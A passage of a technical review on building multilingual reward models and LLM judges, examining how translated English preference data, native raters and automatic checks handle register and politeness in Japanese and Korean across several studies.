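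Describing the situation works better than a fixed rule such as "always be formal", because the same situation calls for different registers in different languages. When Merx and colleagues first described one scenario as a public forum where two people had just met, Gemma 3 used formal language in 72.3% of its Japanese translations but only 7.4% of its German ones. These results look sensible, since Germans often address strangers online informally. But the researchers had meant the scenario to call for formal language, so they changed it to a professional conference. The 93.1% figure comes from this revised version.

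Most preference pairs come without such a description, though the prompt may contain clues. Showing the translator more text may not be enough. In a separate test on French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, Merx and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the whole paragraph around a sentence, and the translations' scores for suiting their purpose fell by 2.3 points out of 100. Scores rose by 6.5 points when the model first wrote a short note on the setting, audience and tone and then used it to translate. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with native speakers ranged from moderate in Khmer to strong in French.

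Korean translations benefit from such notes too. Haznitrama and Oh tested seven language models on difficult lines of dialogue and counted how many criteria for meaning, intention and social fit each translation met.

| What the translator received | Criteria met in Korean |
|---|---|
| The line alone | 32.1% |
| The line and a description of the scene | 35.8% |
| The same, with instructions to analyse purpose and audience | 49.1% |
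| The same, with notes on both languages and cultures | 52.4% |

Even with the fullest instructions, the translations failed to meet nearly half the criteria. But the lines were deliberately hard and came from Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian, so the percentages may not apply to translation from English. The model that judged the translations was also stricter than human raters in three of the four target languages.

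Developers who choose a translator by standard quality scores could easily miss such failures. Haznitrama and Oh looked at the translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro that four automatic measures ranked in the top quarter. Between 10% and 12% of them met no more than 60% of the criteria. Merx and colleagues found that adding instructions lowered the scores on two standard measures even though the translations suited their readers better. One native speaker gave a Khmer translation full marks for meaning but 50 out of 100 for fit, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

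Tuning a model for translation can also weaken its ability to follow instructions about the translation, according to *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), which used formality control as one of its tests. Methods that preserved the model's general abilities did not prevent this loss.

Even perfect formality control would only ensure that both responses suit the reader. It would prevent accidental preferences, but the reward model would still learn nothing about register from the pair. To train the model on register, a developer could translate one response twice, once in the right register and once in the wrong one, and label the right one as preferred. A competent native speaker would again be needed to decide which register is right.

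### A Japanese reward model built from English preferences

The Japanese company Preferred Networks tested several ways of training on translated pairs. In *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* (2026), Yang explains that the company wanted a commercially usable reward model for Japanese that also worked in English. Good Japanese preference data were scarce, and the licences of several strong open datasets allowed only research use. Yang therefore started from English pairs that NVIDIA had released for commercial use, and trained versions of the company's PLaMo language model on them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

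Yang also needed a test, but RewardBench 2, a demanding English benchmark for reward models, had no Japanese version, so Yang translated it. Yang first translated the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response in three separate requests. The Japanese was fluent, but the translator tended to fix faults in the rejected response, which made it harder to tell from the preferred one. It also translated words inconsistently, turning the "bastard" in "bastard princess" into *wagamama* ("selfish") in one place and *basutā* ("buster") in another.

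Translating all three texts in one request solved much of this. Yang tested five reward models on both Japanese versions of the benchmark. None had trained on either version, and all five scored higher on the one whose texts were translated together, by about three points on average.

Translating the whole item has an advantage for register, because a translator needs the prompt to know that "I'll be late" is a message for a boss. Seeing both responses should also make mixed registers rarer. But Yang did not measure register, so the three points show only that the better response became easier to recognise. Developers who use this method should hide the labels from the translator, which might otherwise give the preferred response more polite Japanese.

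### Self-translation bias

Yang made three Japanese versions of the benchmark, using Gemma 4, Qwen3 and the company's own translation model, plamo-translate, and trained a reward model on data from each translator. Every reward model scored highest on the benchmark version from the same translator as its training data. The one trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5 on Gemma's version but 72.1 on plamo-translate's.

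Yang calls this self-translation bias and suggests that a reward model learns to reward its translator's style. This can't fully explain the bias, because both responses in a test item come from the same translator and a general preference for its style would raise both scores equally. The reward model may also have learned how that translator renders particular faults, or it may process the translator's wording more accurately. The translator's style could include habits of register, but Yang did not examine them.

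To reduce the bias, Yang averaged each model's scores over the three versions. By this measure, training only on translated Japanese gave no real improvement in Japanese over training only on the English originals. The apparent gain showed up only when the test and the training data came from the same translator. Japanese-only training also lowered accuracy in English from 81.0 to 73.4.

Training on every pair in both languages worked best. It raised the Japanese average above the English-only model's and kept nearly all of the English accuracy. Adding more sources did not help, and accuracy fell when Yang combined as many as seven. The balance of subjects in the data mattered more than the number of sources.

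The final model has 31 billion parameters and was trained on about 81,000 pairs. It averaged 82.9 in Japanese, against 82.6 for an NVIDIA reward model with 72 billion parameters and 77.9 for the best open model in the comparison. Yang treats the 0.3-point lead over NVIDIA's model as too small to be meaningful. In English, the final model scored 80.9, against 82.6 for NVIDIA's.

The average doesn't fully remove self-translation bias either. The final model was trained on Japanese text from plamo-translate, which also produced one of the three test versions. If familiarity raised the model's score on that version by three points, its average would rise by one point, which is more than its lead over NVIDIA's model. Its five-point lead over the best open model is less likely to be an artefact.

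None of these tests isolates politeness. The benchmark was originally in English, so its correct answers rarely depend on a Japanese verb ending. A score of 82.9 shows that a reward model trained on English preferences can recognise good answers in Japanese, but not whether it would score *okuremasu* above *okureru* in a message to a boss.

### M-RewardBench

The same limit applies to the benchmark that researchers often use to compare reward models across languages. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to convert RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, into 23 languages, including Japanese and Korean. Of the about 2,870 items in each language, half test reasoning, about a quarter test safety, and the rest test chat. In a separate set, reward models choose the better of two translations between English and either German or Chinese.

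People checked the translations, and the researchers removed items that made sense only in English because they depended on its letters, words or grammar, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". They did not look for items whose best answer would depend on a distinction that English lacks.

When Gureja and colleagues replaced an open translation model, NLLB, with Google Translate, reward models scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher. Among the ten best reward models, accuracy in chat and safety was about six points lower in the other languages than in English, but accuracy in reasoning was only 2.3 points lower. Part of that difference may come from tone and wording, which matter more in conversation than in a mathematical proof. Chat and safety judgements are also more subjective than reasoning judgements, even in English.

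The researchers then asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated responses without seeing the original labels. The table shows how often their choices matched the English labels before and after the researchers refined the data.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

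Most of the disagreements were about safety, where the native speakers had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as mistakes, discussed them with the native speakers and changed the labels to fit what the items were meant to test. The higher agreement therefore comes partly from removing bad translations and partly from settling what counts as a good answer.

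In a smaller check, members of the research team who spoke Indonesian or Spanish judged 50 random items. The examples they give of disagreement in Indonesian are again about when to refuse. One is a question about how to "destroy" a chess opponent, and another is about herbal remedies for anxiety.

All three languages have more and less formal words for "you", so these native speakers could have noticed a badly chosen pronoun. But if the translator used the same pronoun in both responses, the speakers had no reason to change their choice. Pairs that carry no information about register should produce high agreement with the English labels. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

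### Translationese

Translation also leaves traces throughout a text, known as translationese, and automatic judges may favor them. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages. Each pair contained a human-written text and a version of it that had gone through machine translation. GPT-4o often preferred the machine version in languages with little training data, but seldom in those with plenty.

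The bias was stronger when the machine version was closer to English in the model's internal representation and easier for the model to predict from an English translation. A judge with this bias might prefer a response that follows English sentence patterns to one with the omissions and hints of natural Japanese. But Japanese is in the top class of the scale that Zhang and colleagues used to sort languages by available data, and Korean is one class below, so the effect is probably small in both. Javanese, which has an elaborate system of speech levels and much less data, may be at greater risk.

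Ordinary translated preference pairs don't directly reward translationese, because both responses contain it. But a reward model trained on these pairs may misjudge natural Japanese, because it differs from everything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' training method reduced translationese bias by 56% to 80% on three datasets, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also raised accuracy on M-RewardBench to 91.4%, but neither result measures politeness.

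Developers of automatic judges have also found that some parts of the data are better left in English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges on Spanish and Basque material, and the judges agreed better with reference judgements when the scoring criteria stayed in English. *M-Prometheus* (2025) had a language model write prompts and responses directly in five other languages instead of translating them. It kept the written feedback in English because training on translated feedback gave poor results.

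### When translation is good enough

Translation is often the only affordable way to get enough data. NVIDIA's paid raters labelled roughly 560 Japanese pairs, while Yang's model trained on about 81,000. Once the translation software is set up, adding another language costs little, which matters most for languages where a developer can't recruit raters.

Much of what a reward model needs to learn doesn't depend on register. A wrong sum or a crashing program is an error whether the response is written in *hae* or *hapsyo*. Translation even seems to preserve much of what makes a message polite or rude, since accuracy fell only slightly on translated Korean requests in the TyDiP experiment.

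The risk is greatest for prompts that ask for a message to a particular person, and developers could handle those separately. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which presents a set of Korean speech benchmarks, took a similar approach when translation would have made a question meaningless. It replaced an English test of adjective order with a Korean test of particles and endings, in which test-takers choose, for example, between *hakgyo-eseo* and *hakgyo-e* in "I met a friend at school". Developers could likewise translate the mathematics and programming pairs and ask native speakers to write new ones for emails, apologies and refusals.

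## Do native speakers' preferences train better models?

Preferences from native speakers seem to help when a chat model needs local knowledge or a locally suitable tone. For general quality, such as following instructions or solving problems, reward models trained on English preferences often work well in other languages. The studies behind these two findings mostly measured different things, so they conflict less than their headline results suggest. No published study appears to have compared native speakers' preferences with English preferences on register alone.

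### How English preferences carry over

Most reward models are built on language models that were trained on text in many languages and represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. If a reward model learns from English labels to give a low score to an answer that ignores the question, it will often give a low score to a Korean answer with the same fault.

Register is a harder case because English pairs contain no contrast like the one between *hae* and *hapsyo*. The reward model might score the two Korean drafts to the bank's help desk equally, or it might treat *hapsyo* like formal English and favour it in business messages, which would be correct for the bank.

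Hong, Lee and colleagues tested transfer into Korean (*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, 2025). They gathered about 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Korean, Spanish, Italian and Chinese, and trained one reward model on the English originals and one on each translation, starting from two small multilingual models. The table shows accuracy on a Korean translation of RewardBench.

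| Test category | Llama, Korean training | Llama, English training | Qwen, Korean training | Qwen, English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.6 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| Harder chat | 58.8 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Safety | 80.9 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | 60.1 | 73.0 | 61.4 | 73.6 |
| Average | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |

Training on English gave a 4.3-point lead with both Llama and Qwen, but reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming, accounts for at least 70% of that lead. Across the other three categories, the lead averaged only 1.4 points with Llama and 1.7 with Qwen. In Chinese, the reward models trained on Chinese text scored 11 to 14 points higher on ordinary chat than those trained on English.

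Neither side of this comparison used native speakers' preferences. The Korean reward models were trained on the same English labels, attached to machine-translated text, so their lower scores suggest that translation made the training data somewhat worse. Preferred Networks likewise found no real benefit in Japanese from training on translated pairs alone.

Register could hardly have changed the scores, because the benchmark's labels come from English. Even if 2% of the test pairs depended on a Korean verb ending, a reward model that got all of them wrong would lose only two points.

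Hong and colleagues think English training works well because it changes the original language model least. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations of the five versions were. Training on Korean text made these representations most similar to each other, while training on English kept them closest to the original model's. A reward model that represents different languages similarly might lose distinctions that exist in only one of them, such as speech levels, but the researchers did not test this.

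They also used the reward models to tune a chat model. The chat model wrote four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and they trained the chat model on those pairs with DPO. An LLM judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person, then compared the tuned models' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The chat models tuned with English reward models did at least as well as the others in all four languages. But if the judge ignored speech levels, a response could still win despite using the wrong speech level.

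Transfer from English has limits even for general quality. Hong and colleagues tested four existing reward models and judges, which scored 86.7% to 90.4% on the English benchmark but 71.5% to 75.6% in Korean.

### Human ratings from another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Reuse Your Rewards*, because they trained their same-language reward models on human ratings of text in the target language. They used ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and of chat responses in English, Spanish and Russian. To improve a model's Spanish summaries, for example, they could use a reward model trained on ratings of Spanish summaries or one trained on ratings of English summaries.

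In the best cases, self-described native or advanced speakers preferred a model tuned with another language's reward model to the untuned version more than 70% of the time. Sometimes the other language's reward model gave better results than the same-language one. These human tests covered only some language pairs, with 100 or 250 comparisons each. With 100 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about ten points.

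Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn accidental preferences for particular words. A Spanish model can get higher scores from a Spanish reward model by using words that the reward model overrates, but it seldom writes the English words that an English reward model overrates. Their direct evidence for this is weak, because a formula based only on which words a summary contained explained almost as much of the variation in scores when reward models judged another language (63%) as when they judged their own (65%).

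If the explanation is right, the same protection could make a reward model less sensitive to register. Korean speech levels also depend on particular endings, so a model that ignores accidental Korean word preferences might ignore meaningful ones too.

The tests in *Reuse Your Rewards* would probably not reveal such a loss. A news summary addresses nobody in particular, and its genre largely determines its style. The chat responses gave more chance to detect a loss, since Spanish and Russian have formal and informal words for "you", but the researchers did not score register separately. They acknowledge that people may judge culture-specific tasks differently across languages.

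### Multilingual preferences without native raters

Researchers can also produce preferences in many languages without asking native speakers. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues did this for 23 languages in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), using prompts machine-translated from English. For each prompt, one model from the company Cohere answered in English, and software translated its answer into the target language. A more multilingual Cohere model answered directly in that language. A reward model then chose between the two answers.

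Dang and colleagues used these preferences to tune Aya 23, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and compared the result with the untuned version. The tuned model won 46.4% of comparisons across the 23 languages when tuned on English preferences alone, and 53.4% when tuned on preferences in all 23. Ties were possible, so a model could win less than half the time and still win more often than it lost. With DPO and the number of pairs fixed at 50,000, adding languages raised the win rate from 43.3% to 47.0%.

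This result is consistent with the success of English reward models in Korean. Hong and colleagues trained the reward model in English but tuned the chat model on Korean responses. Aya's English-only version had no such tuning in the other languages.

Aya's win rate isn't evidence that native raters train better models. The translated answer lost in 91% of the pairs, so the preferences may mainly have taught Aya to avoid translationese and imitate the more multilingual model. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, and the general test prompts were designed to avoid culture-specific references, so a misplaced honorific was unlikely to affect the win rate.

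In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) applied an English-trained reward model to 14 European languages. A chat model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a response about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, because earlier work on English had found such pairs more useful than pairs with the worst response.

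They tuned two chat models this way. In the seven main languages, an LLM judge preferred both tuned models to the originals, with win rates from 53.8% to 66.3%. A second judge mostly gave smaller margins, and the smaller model's win rate with that judge was just below 50% in Danish and lower still in English. The first judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the language model underlying the reward model, so the two may share some preferences.

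Zhang and colleagues did no human evaluation, tested neither Japanese nor Korean, and did not directly measure how well the reward model ranked responses in each language. If some German responses to a prompt use the informal *du* and others the formal *Sie*, the reward model ranks them without having been trained on any German speaker's choice between the two.

Pokharel and colleagues found that their training method identified preferred responses better than the alternative methods in every language they tested except English. They suggest that their edited translations from English may have taught preferences slightly different from those in native English data.

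### Native judgements on cultural questions

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on subjects that general English datasets rarely cover. It contains 3,490 questions, mainly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and 31,700 responses. The questions cover cultural entities such as local foods, opinions about those entities, social norms, everyday common sense, and language such as proverbs and slang. Native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 of the questions on norms and common sense, drawing on online posts about culture shock.

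Five Japanese raters scored the Japanese responses from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Four others rescored samples of the responses, and agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question formed a preference pair.

Guo and colleagues used DPO to tune four models on these pairs and, separately, on two general datasets. The general datasets were NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference and a machine translation of OpenOrca, a synthetic English dataset. The table shows average scores on 150 Japanese questions kept out of training. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a human reference.

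| Model | Before tuning | OpenOrca, 12,900 pairs | HelpSteer3, about 200 pairs | CARE, 757 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 5.09 | 5.06 | 4.97 | 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.78 | 3.65 | 3.80 | 3.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.63 | 2.55 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.34 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 2.35 |

CARE did best with every model, even against a dataset 17 times as large. But it raised scores by less than half a point, and Mistral's barely changed. With Gemma, switching the training method from DPO to KTO added 0.19 points, about as much as the CARE data had.

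Extra training on Japanese text raised scores far more than tuning on the CARE preference data did. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that had this extra training. Before any tuning on CARE, they scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than the ordinary versions, and tuning then added another 0.1 to 0.4. A developer whose model handles Japanese poorly may therefore gain more from Japanese text than from better preference labels.

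The comparison with general datasets doesn't isolate the effect of using native raters. CARE's training and test questions come from the same pool, so its models were tested on a subject they had trained on. OpenOrca covers other subjects, and its text is synthetic and translated. HelpSteer3 had human raters fluent in Japanese, but it supplied few Japanese pairs, and those weren't about culture.

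Another of the paper's experiments shows that the subject of the preference pairs matters. In the Chinese and Arabic data, native raters judged answers about both their own culture and foreign ones. When Guo and colleagues tuned Llama on these pairs, it did better on local questions after training on local pairs than after training on the same number of foreign pairs, and best after training on a mixture.

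Japanese speakers said they knew the answers to 87% of the questions about social norms without looking them up, but to only 17% of those about cultural entities. Native raters may therefore contribute most where they know the answer from daily life, which should include much of register.

The raters were judging whether responses met Japanese expectations, so they could have marked one down for unsuitable honorifics. The test was less likely to penalize these, because GPT-4o compared answers with a reference, probably mainly on content. A model could therefore score well for correctly explaining how to address a superior, even if it addressed the user too casually.

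### Whose labels, and in which language?

In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) tried to separate the effect of the raters' country from that of the text's language. One dataset contained short sentences that people in Japan had labelled as morally wrong or acceptable. The other, ETHICS, contained similar sentences labelled by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other language and used DPO to train three Japanese models on each of the four versions. The table shows their accuracy on new sentences from the Japanese dataset.

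| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese labels, Japanese text | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese labels, English text | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English speakers' labels, Japanese text | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English speakers' labels, English text | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

For all three models, Japanese labels translated into English worked better than English speakers' labels translated into Japanese. The difference was 18.6 points for CALM2 but less than one point for Swallow. This suggests that moral norms can be harder to transfer than language.

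One test sentence translates as "I'm addicted to gambling", which is labeled as wrong in the Japanese dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified it as not morally wrong, while CALM2 classified it as wrong after training on the Japanese labels. The correct label doesn't depend on the verb ending, so the experiment supports using local raters for moral norms but doesn't test register.

The two groups of raters also labelled different sentences and were recruited through different websites. Since the test sentences came from the Japanese dataset, models trained on it may have benefited from familiar subjects and wording. To separate these effects, both groups would have to label the same sentences.

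In a second experiment, mostly English preferences helped considerably. Jinnai translated user prompts from Chatbot Arena into Japanese and had CALM2 write two responses to each. A reward model then chose between them. Only about 0.4% of the messages in its training data were Japanese.

Tuning on its choices raised CALM2's accuracy on the Japanese moral test from 55.6% to 72.1%, which is 72% of the improvement from training directly on the Japanese labels. Some of this gain may have come from understanding the questions better rather than understanding Japanese morality better, since CALM2's score on a general Japanese test also rose, from 6.1 to 6.7. Its accuracy on ETHICS fell from 75.4% to 61.2%, although Jinnai writes in the conclusion that both moral tests improved. Jinnai suggests that the Japanese tuning weakened the model's English.

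### MENLO

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing register. Its dataset, from Meta, contains 6,423 preference pairs and 81,014 human annotations in 47 language varieties, including Japanese and Korean. European and Mexican Spanish count as separate varieties, as do Hindi written in Devanagari and in Latin letters.

The researchers drew on the linguist Allan Bell's theory that speakers adapt their style to their audience, so many of their prompts suggest a particular audience. One asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. The team wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers from the relevant region translated them and added local details. Language models then wrote two responses to each prompt.

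At least three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities. Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence. Tone covers whether the response is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. Localized tone covers cultural relevance, formality and politeness, humour, and linguistic nuance. Localized factuality covers accuracy about the local setting.

Prompts about formality and politeness have their own scoring guide. A response gets 1 if it is too formal or too informal for the context, 3 if it has no serious formality errors but doesn't use the most suitable polite forms, and 5 if its tone fits perfectly. By these rules, a message to a bank in the casual *hae* style should score very low, and so should one to an old friend in the formal *hapsyo* style. NVIDIA's raters had no comparable instruction.

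### How MENLO chose and tested its raters

An outside company recruited most of the raters, where possible from regions where the language was commonly used. All of these raters had to pass the company's fluency certification. Meta also hired one expert for each of 43 varieties after a 30-minute language interview. The experts commented on the guidelines and supplied reference scores, which the researchers used to find mistakes in the other raters' work.

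Raters then took practice tests on each of the four qualities, with the researchers' own scores as the answer key, and anyone below 80% had to retrain. But the tests used English examples, so a Korean rater could pass by applying the scoring guide correctly, without showing they knew when *hapsyo* was suitable. The fluency certification and the experts' checks may have caught some weak raters, but the paper describes no separate test of pragmatic competence in each language.

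In a pilot, the researchers rated localized tone themselves in five languages they spoke (Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian) and struggled to agree. They revised the prompts, gave raters more concrete guidelines and built a new rating tool. Agreement in those languages then rose from 0.75 in the pilot to 0.84 in the final dataset.

That figure is the share of rating pairs that differed by no more than one point. The measure is lenient because two raters choosing scores at random would come that close 52% of the time. German and Hindi both rose from 0.74 to 0.92, while Italian fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The researchers changed several things at once, so the pilot can't show which change helped.

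Agreement about localized tone, measured by the stricter Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79 in Japanese and 0.80 in Korean. These values are high, but in both languages raters agreed less about localized tone than about any of the other three qualities. The figures combine formality with humour and other aspects of tone, so they don't show how often raters agreed about verb endings.

### English-only and multilingual judges

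Whitehouse and colleagues used the ratings to train LLM judges. A judge scored both responses to a prompt, and the researchers checked whether its scores gave the same winner, or the same tie, as the human ratings. The table shows how often a judge built on Qwen3-4B matched the human result.

| Judge's training | All pairs | Tone | Localized tone | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 66.8% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 63.2% |
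| English ratings only | 56.5% | 68.8% | 57.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Ratings in all 47 varieties | 60.0% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% |

Training the judge on English ratings alone made it slightly worse overall than no training. It became better at judging ordinary tone but worse at judging localized tone, where multilingual ratings helped most.

The percentages for localized tone are based on 453 test pairs. The untrained judge got 274 right, the English-trained judge 260 and the multilingual judge 306. The drop of 14 pairs after English training could be chance, but the gap of 46 between the two trained judges is less likely to be. Part of that gap may be due to the multilingual judge having more training data, since only four of the 47 varieties are English and each variety has about the same number of pairs.

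The Japanese and Korean samples are too small to support a conclusion. They contain about 39 and 38 pairs across all four qualities, so one pair changes the score by about 2.6 points. After English-only training, the judge got five more Japanese pairs wrong and two more Korean pairs right.

### Do people notice the improvement?

Whitehouse and colleagues next used the multilingual judge as a reward model to tune Qwen3-4B as a chat model. They left out localized factuality, which the judge handled badly. Human raters compared the tuned and original versions in ten of the varieties: Arabic, German, US English, French, Hindi in both scripts, Brazilian Portuguese, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. A different judge, built on Llama 4 Scout, scored the models in the same ten varieties.

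| Scored by | Tuned model preferred | Original preferred | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |
| Human raters | 55.7% | 35.2% | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |

People confirmed that the tuned model was better, which makes this stronger evidence than an automatic score alone. But their ratings showed less than half the gain that the judge's did, and they preferred the original model far more often than the judge did. The experiment also didn't include a chat model tuned with an English-only judge, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the non-English ratings.

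The researchers suspect that LLM judges reward exaggerated native style, but they did not test this. In Japanese, this might be a message with more honorifics than a native writer would use.

Shared training could also have inflated the Llama judge's score, because that judge was trained on the same human ratings as the judge that supplied the rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was even larger, at 1.16 points across all 47 varieties, when the judge was GPT-4.1, which was not trained on those ratings.

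### How far the findings conflict

The sharpest apparent conflict is between *Reuse Your Rewards* and Jinnai's experiment. *Reuse Your Rewards* found that ratings from another language sometimes worked better than ratings from the same language, while Jinnai found that labels from Japan beat foreign labels even after translation into English. But *Reuse Your Rewards* mostly tested summaries, and a summary that leaves out the main point is bad in any language. Jinnai tested moral judgements, which can differ between countries.

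The English-trained MENLO judge fits both results, since it improved on ordinary tone but did worse on localized tone. Register probably includes some aspects that transfer from English and some that don't. An English reward model might carry over a preference for formal wording with strangers, but it is less likely to learn when Japanese or Korean speakers expect a particular honorific.

Researchers could test this prediction by having native Korean raters and an English-trained reward model label the same pairs of Korean responses. They would then tune one chat model on each set of labels, so that only the source of the preferences differed. Native speakers could judge the chat models' messages to strangers, colleagues and friends, and automatic checks of speech level could supplement their judgments.

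## Can a language model replace the native rater?

A language model can do some of a native rater's work. It can identify which Korean speech level a response uses, with help from a simple check on sentence endings. There is much less evidence that it can identify which level a situation calls for, and hardly any on how its ratings balance an unsuitable level against a useful fact.

Developers already let models choose between responses. A reward model picked the preferred answers in Cohere's data for 23 languages, and Meta used the MENLO judge to tune a chat model. LLM judges are faster and cheaper than people, and they can label data in languages for which developers can't find raters.

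Researchers have used language models as judges more often than they have checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used these judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight reported no check at all. The papers used judges to evaluate text rather than to label preference pairs, but the same weaknesses would affect labels.

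To compare the two Korean drafts to the bank's help desk, a judge must tell the *hae* ending from the *hapsyo* ending and know which suits a stranger. If the casual draft contains a detail that the formal one lacks, the judge must also decide whether the detail or the formality matters more.

### Recognising a speech level

LoCar tests recognition directly. Jeong and colleagues needed an LLM judge to evaluate Korean car assistants, so they compared eight candidates with the majority label of three people on each of 803 items. In the 251 items about speech level, the judge had to decide whether every sentence in a response kept to a stated level. The other items concern qualities such as conciseness.

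The judges' agreement with the reference averaged 0.69. They confused the two polite levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding a check of sentence endings raised average agreement to 0.94.

| Judge | *Hae*, judge alone | *Haeyo*, judge alone | *Hapsyo*, judge alone | *Hapsyo*, with ending check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90% | 84% | 78% | 87% |
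| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 83% | 74% | 96% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 | 87% | 76% | 50% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86% | 75% | 48% | 100% |
| HCX-DASH-002 | 68% | 55% | 39% | 100% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 75% | 56% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76% | 54% | 39% | 100% |

The three scores of 39% probably came from accepting every response in the *hapsyo* test. People accepted 21 of the 54 responses, or 39%, so a judge that accepted all of them would get exactly that score. A judge that rejected all of them would have scored 61%, which is better than GPT-5 mini did.

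For the ending check, GPT-4o mini splits a response into sentences, and a program compares the end of each sentence with the endings of the required level. The ending *-yo* belongs to *haeyo*, so a response that should be in *hapsyo* fails if even one sentence ends in *-yo*. A response that passes goes on to the LLM judge, which can still reject it.

In the *hapsyo* test, the improvement in agreement seems to have come almost entirely from the program. The three models that had scored 39% without it agreed with people on all 54 responses with its help. If those models accepted every response, the program must have caught all 33 faulty ones by itself. DeepSeek scored lower, probably because it also rejected seven responses that people had accepted.

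These figures may overstate how much the check helps. Jeong and colleagues added it after seeing the judges perform poorly in this comparison, so testing it on new responses would be fairer. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

The check can't determine which speech level is right, because someone has to specify the required level. In LoCar's main experiments, that level was chosen at random. A message to a bank written entirely in *hae* would pass if the developer had asked for *hae*. If the developer had asked for *hapsyo*, a polite message with one *haeyo* sentence would fail, although mixing the two levels is normal.

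The check also ignores everything before the ending. The café phrase *keopi naosyeotseumnida* has a proper *hapsyo* ending, but its verb applies an honorific to the coffee. A similar program for Japanese would accept *dōzo itadaite kudasai*, which ends politely but uses a humble verb for the client who is about to eat.

Chat models also have trouble with speech levels when they write. Jeong and colleagues told eleven models which level to use. GPT-5.1 kept to the requested level in 99% of its responses for *hae*, 81% for *haeyo* and 71% for *hapsyo*. The averages for all eleven models were 87%, 55% and 66%. A developer who draws both responses in a pair from such models may therefore get two responses that both change level partway through.

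Recognition can also vary between related languages. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the people described in Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia articles and the honorifics used for them. In a sample of 100 articles per language, GPT-4o matched native speakers on 93% of labels in Hindi (Cohen's kappa 0.78) and 85% in Bengali (kappa 0.47). Native speakers agreed with each other on at least 98% of labels in both languages. Testing GPT-4o only in Hindi would therefore have given little reason to trust its labels in Bengali.

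### Knowing which form fits

J-PragEval, Braun's set of Japanese items, tests whether a model's preferred reply suits the situation. Braun tried it on one model, TinySwallow, which has only 1.5 billion parameters. A simple classifier identified the kind of honorific situation with 96% accuracy from the model's internal activity just before the reply. But the model preferred the suitable reply only 55% of the time in one kind of situation and 34% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

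This could mean that a model can represent a social situation without using that information to choose its words, but Braun's figures are inconsistent. Braun also reports that the model's preference changed with the situation on 93% of items. If the suitable reply changes too, the model is either right in both situations or wrong in both on each of those items, so its two accuracies could differ by at most 7 percentage points, but they differ by 21. If the same reply suits both situations, the accuracies should add up to at least 93%, but they add up to 89%.

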